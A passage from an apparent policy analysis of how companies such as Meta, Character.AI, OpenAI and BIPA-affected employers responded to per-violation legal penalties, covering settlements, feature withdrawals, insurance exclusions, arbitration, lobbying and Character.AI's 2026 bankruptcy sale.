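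The simplest response to BIPA was to comply. White Castle began asking workers for consent in 2018, when lawsuits against other Illinois employers were multiplying. A consent form costs almost nothing compared with damages of $1,000 per worker, so many employers probably adopted one because of the suits. But a form doesn't reduce the data a company collects when its clocks scan workers' fingers, and a worker who objects may have little choice but to sign.

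In September 2019, Facebook stopped turning on face recognition by default for new users. A month earlier, a federal appeals court had allowed the BIPA class action against the company to proceed. But the Federal Trade Commission's privacy order that July had also required Facebook to get consent for new uses of face recognition, so it might have made the change without BIPA.

Nobody seems to have measured how many Illinois employers gave up biometric clocks. A good study would compare Illinois with a similar state before and after the 2019 *Rosenbach* decision, which made BIPA suits much easier to bring. Suppose 20 percent of employers in both Illinois and Indiana used such clocks before the decision, and the share then fell to 12 percent in Illinois and rose to 24 percent in Indiana. If the two states would otherwise have followed the same trend, the decision reduced use by 12 percentage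 points. The 2024 amendment, which limited most workers to one recovery, offers a second test. If employers mainly feared damages for every scan, use should have risen again after it passed. Researchers would also need to check whether the remaining users had obtained consent, or they would miss the employers that kept their clocks and complied.

### Limits on teenagers

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states includes the largest product changes so far from a case with per-violation claims. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids' safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 will get at most two hours a day on Meta's apps and none between midnight and 6 a.m. They won't see "likes" or have cosmetic surgery filters, and notifications will be off by default at night and during school. Meta must also respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful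 content in less than half a day. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

The lawsuit clearly caused these changes, since they are terms of the settlement, but it is less clear how much the states' $1.4 trillion penalty claim contributed. James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, gave Smalley several reasons for Meta to settle, including the growing number of lawsuits, its losses in New Mexico and Los Angeles, and parents' anger. The Los Angeles litigation concerns injuries to individual users, so it doesn't depend on a fixed sum per violation. Meta also knew that a court could order design changes without awarding penalties.

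Speta described the new restrictions as "designed to reduce engagement." A two-hour limit cuts harmless use along with harmful use, and teenagers can open another app when their time runs out. Meta has urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same standard, and the amount it eventually pays will depend on how many rivals accept fines. Answering reports faster is more clearly a safety improvement, provided Meta also acts on them.

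Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. It described its measures as in many respects "more conservative than our peers" (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company announced the change about two weeks after California enacted SB 243, which imposes liability of $1,000 per violation, but before the law took effect and before Kentucky sued. By then, it had faced a wrongful death suit for a year. The statute may have influenced the decision, but the death and the resulting publicity are at least as likely an explanation.

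Similarly, OpenAI announced its parental controls in September 2025, a week after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. They are seeking damages for the harm they say ChatGPT did to their son, not a fixed sum per violation.

Removing minors from a chatbot lowers a company's exposure under laws that protect minors, whether or not the chatbot becomes safer, but the company has to know which users are minors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that dozens of attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that Character.AI's restriction covers only users whom it correctly identifies, doesn't apply to a feature called Stories, and "could be rolled back at any time." Better identification requires more information about all users, including adults. Estimating ages from face scans could also create new exposure under BIPA.

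### Features that companies withdrew

In January 2018, Google's Arts & Culture app let people match selfies with museum portraits, but not in Illinois or Texas. Sony doesn't sell its Aibo robot dog, which recognizes faces, to Illinois residents, citing the state's biometric law. In May 2022, Meta switched off some augmented-reality filters and avatars in the same two states. It denied that the features used face recognition and said it wanted to avoid meritless litigation.

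These are the best examples of companies responding to per-violation penalties, because national publicity can't explain why a feature disappeared in Chicago but stayed available in Milwaukee. Google kept its selfie feature out of Texas four years before the state brought its first biometric case, which suggests that a penalty can have some effect before anyone enforces it.

The effect on users is harder to judge. People who couldn't use a portrait-matching game missed little and kept their face scans private. But when Meta began testing face recognition in 2024 to catch scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' pictures, it excluded Illinois, Texas and several foreign jurisdictions. Fear of liability may have delayed a feature that protects people in those places from fraud.

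In November 2021, Facebook shut down its photo-tagging system worldwide and said it would delete face templates for more than a billion people. A judge had approved its $650 million BIPA settlement that February. The company's stated reasons were public concern about the technology and a lack of clear rules from regulators. The settlement was probably only part of the reason, since a worldwide shutdown would be a surprisingly broad response to one state's law.

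Clearview agreed in 2022 to stop giving most private companies access to its face database, but it did so to settle a BIPA suit in which the American Civil Liberties Union sought a court order and no damages.

Meta has also warned that the Cambridge Analytica verdict could significantly affect its ability to operate in New Mexico, according to TechSpot's *Cambridge Analytica's fallout is still costing Meta* (2026). A rough calculation gives the warning some plausibility. Meta's advertising revenue was $63 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $250 billion. If 40 percent of that comes from the United States, and New Mexico's share of the US total matches its share of the population, Meta earns about $620 million a year from the state. The $25 billion penalty equals about 40 years of that revenue.

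Leaving the state wouldn't cancel the penalty, which is for past statements. It makes financial sense only if Meta expects future penalties in the state to exceed its future profits there. Even then, leaving might not fully protect Meta, since the jury counted residents who had never used Facebook. The warning is better evidence of Meta's legal argument than of its plans.

### Insurance exclusions

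Some companies tried to make their insurers pay for BIPA claims. In 2021 the Illinois Supreme Court held that West Bend Mutual had to defend a tanning salon accused of sharing a customer's fingerprint data without permission. The salon had an ordinary business policy. West Bend pointed to an exclusion for laws such as the TCPA, but the court found that the exclusion covered only laws about methods of communication, such as calls and faxes.

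Insurers have written exclusions that name BIPA or biometric data. This is fairly direct evidence that the law changed their behavior, because insurers have little reason to name a single state's statute unless claims under it worry them. The exclusions could improve or reduce safety. A salon without coverage has more reason to get consent or stop scanning, but if it does neither, it may be unable to compensate its customers.

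Exclusions for AI are more recent and broader. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. These forms also exclude claims for defamation, copyright infringement and physical injury. Insurers would have reason to worry about such claims even without per-violation penalties in chatbot laws, so the exclusions are weak evidence of those penalties' effect.

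### Contracts and arbitration

AI developers use contracts to pass some of the risk to the businesses that build on their models. OpenAI's business terms have required customers to indemnify it, meaning to cover its costs, when outsiders bring claims over the customers' applications. Software companies used clauses like this long before states passed chatbot laws, but the new penalties make these clauses more valuable to the developer. If a fault in a model's weights led to claims over 100 chatbots, each operator could have to pay for its own defense and the developer's, though none of them could repair the fault.

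Companies can use consumer contracts to limit their exposure to users' claims without correcting the violation. OpenAI's terms have required most American users to take disputes to individual arbitration, a private process with no jury, and to give up class actions. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld clauses of this kind in 2011. Suppose a missing disclosure gives two million users a claim for $1,000 each. A class action would put $2 billion at stake, but if one user in 1,000 files an individual claim, the company owes at most $2 million, plus fees.

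Lawyers have partly countered arbitration clauses by filing thousands of demands at once. The company normally pays most of the fees, which grow with the number of demands. In 2022 about 50,000 people filed BIPA demands against Samsung over face recognition in its photo app. Samsung refused to pay the initial fees of about $4 million, and in 2024 the Seventh Circuit held that the trial judge should not have ordered it to pay. In 2021, after more than 75,000 demands, many of them over recordings by its Alexa assistant, Amazon dropped its arbitration clause and let customers sue in court.

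Arbitration clauses don't protect companies from state attorneys general, who never agreed to them. This may be one reason the largest chatbot penalty claims so far have come from states.

### Lobbying over penalties

Companies can also try to change the law. Illinois business groups lobbied for limits on BIPA for years before the legislature adopted the 2024 amendment, though the *Cothron* decision had also put pressure on legislators to act.

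The maximum penalty fell sharply between California's two bills on advanced AI. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its maximum penalty was 10 percent of the training cost for a first serious violation, or at least $10 million, and 30 percent for later ones. Its successor, SB 53, caps penalties at $1 million. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, but they objected to much more than the penalties, and Newsom's veto message criticized the bill's focus on the size and cost of models.

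OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The following month, investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. The fund wants one national set of rules instead of 50 different ones. National rules would relieve companies of state reporting duties and design rules as well as penalties, so it is hard to say which they most want to avoid. For a company facing billions of dollars in claims, $100 million is little to spend on even a modest chance that federal law will override state laws.

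### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, according to a court filing made the next day, high costs, potential litigation liabilities, and "regulatory engagement" had contributed to the company's shortage of cash.

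Neither explanation mentions civil penalties. The company said that its enormous legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

Character.AI's accounts support this. Bot Mutiny cites figures that Koebler's outlet, 404 Media, took from the chief executive's declaration. From January through August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its monthly revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million. At that rate of spending, it would have lost about $4.2 million even in its best month, before legal costs. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and many employees had quit because they doubted that it would survive.

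Kentucky was the only state whose attorney general had sued Character.AI. The state sought civil penalties, an injunction and the company's profits, according to Bloomberg Government. The possible total was still far more than the company could pay. Company records showed 21.6 million US accounts by March 2025, including 2.1 million whose owners gave an age under 18. Kentucky's share by population would be about 290,000 accounts, including 28,000 held by declared minors. At $2,000 per account, the maximum penalty would be $580 million for all accounts or $56 million for the minors' accounts alone.

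Character.AI's assets are likely to bring in less than either amount. On December 2 the company announced two winning bids. Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and certain legal claims, and Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid just over $32 million for the chatbot platform (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Together the bids equal about six months of Character.AI's losses. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

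Bankruptcy weakens civil penalties further. A state can generally continue a consumer-protection suit against a bankrupt company, but it can't collect the money outside the bankruptcy process. In a full liquidation, penalties that don't compensate anyone for a loss are paid only after ordinary creditors' claims. A buyer in a court-supervised sale also usually takes the assets free of the seller's debts. The chatbot can therefore keep running under a new owner while the penalty for past conduct goes unpaid.

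This may explain why the attorneys general asked for conditions on the sale instead of money. On October 14, 40 of them filed a notice with the bankruptcy court, after talks with the company about their concerns had failed. Bot Mutiny reports that they wanted any buyer to:

- check ages without relying only on the birthdates that users enter
- restrict minors' open-ended chats
- remove characters that pose as therapists, doctors or lawyers
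- provide safeguards for users in crisis
- run a privacy program
- let users opt out of targeted advertising on all their devices
- train models on chats only as far as users and parents had validly agreed
- let all users delete their data before a sale
- stop making misleading claims about safety or about whether characters are human

The notice reserved the states' right to object to a sale and to ask for an ombudsman to protect users' privacy. The states soon objected to the auction rules, and the judge indicated on October 30 that he would overrule the objection. The standard contract that the company then offered bidders contained none of the nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). It also specified that state investigations would not count as a serious problem with what the buyer was getting.

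On November 23, a larger group of 42 attorneys general formally challenged the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) lists their requests. They asked the court to reject the proposed terms, to refuse Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, and to deny it a $350,000 fee if another bidder won. They also wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data. They complained that Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks that it had not disclosed to the court, the states or users.

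In its December announcement, Character.AI said that no accounts of users under 18, or data associated with them, would go to Smirks and Pangs. It did not credit the states, but the timing suggests that their challenge helped. Adults' chat histories will still transfer so that those users can keep using their accounts. The states believe that the company recorded a significant number of children as adults, so the exclusion may miss them. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

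### Meta's profits and share price

Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026 included a $9.89 billion charge for its August settlement with the states. Without it, operating income would have been about $22.9 billion instead of $13 billion, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). The charge is well below the $17.1 billion the attorneys general announced. Meta may have recorded only the part it thought it would probably pay, since the final amount depends partly on its rivals.

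The $25 billion New Mexico order came a few hours before Meta published these results on October 21. New Mexico's lawyers had wanted a penalty that would hurt the share price, but the shares were trading 2 percent higher after the order, the Associated Press reported. They ended the regular session up 0.47 percent and rose about 6.7 percent after the results, according to the Korean news site iNews24 (정, 2026, *메타 3분기 매출 26% 늘었지만⋯소송 비용에 순익 부진*).

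It would be wrong to conclude that investors considered the penalty unimportant. A share price responds only to news that investors didn't expect, so

expected change in price ≈ −(new expected payment − old expected payment) ÷ market value

Meta was worth nearly $2 trillion. Even if investors had expected it to pay nothing and now expected it to pay the whole $25 billion, its shares should have fallen by only about 1.25 percent, which is within an ordinary day's movement. Investors already knew that the state wanted at least $35 billion, so $25 billion may have been a relief. They also expected an appeal. If the order raised the amount they expected Meta to pay from $5 billion to $8 billion, its shares would fall by about 0.15 percent, which is too little to detect.

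Meta's shares later rose 6.7 percent because its revenue had beaten forecasts. The rise added about $134 billion to the company's value, more than five times the penalty. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, warned analysts that legal matters "could significantly impact our business," according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta is still contesting the penalty, so its effect on the company's conduct may not be visible for years.

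### Safer products or smaller ones

Few of these responses include any measurement of harm. The table lists what each response changed and, separately, what evidence would show that people are safer.

| Response | Direct effect | What would show greater safety | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent forms | Workers get notice | Fewer unwanted scans or data leaks | Federal privacy orders |
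| Limits on teenagers | Less use by identified minors | Less harm, counting use of other apps | Injury suits, publicity, possible injunctions |
| Blocked features | Less service and less data | Privacy gains greater than the lost benefits | Few, when only certain states lose the feature |
| Insurance exclusions | Policyholders bear more of the cost | More care by uninsured companies | Other kinds of AI claim |
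| Indemnities and arbitration | Customers or users bear more of the cost | Repairs by whoever now pays | Longstanding business practice |
| Bankruptcy | Old penalties may go unpaid | Enforceable conditions on the new owner | Computing costs and low revenue |

There is little public evidence that companies have kept fewer records to avoid penalties, but a company that did so would have no reason to announce it. Litigation can also force companies to keep more records. In 2025 a judge in a copyright case temporarily ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, over the company's objection that this harmed users' privacy.

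Meta's auditor may eventually provide better evidence if the findings become public. Reports of harmful content and Meta's response times can be measured before and after the changes. For chatbots, a comparable test would send the same set of simulated conversations to each new version and count the dangerous replies. A lower rate after a state introduced a penalty would not prove that the penalty caused the drop, since newer models may improve anyway. The evidence would be much stronger if the failures that the law penalizes fell more than similar ones it doesn't cover.
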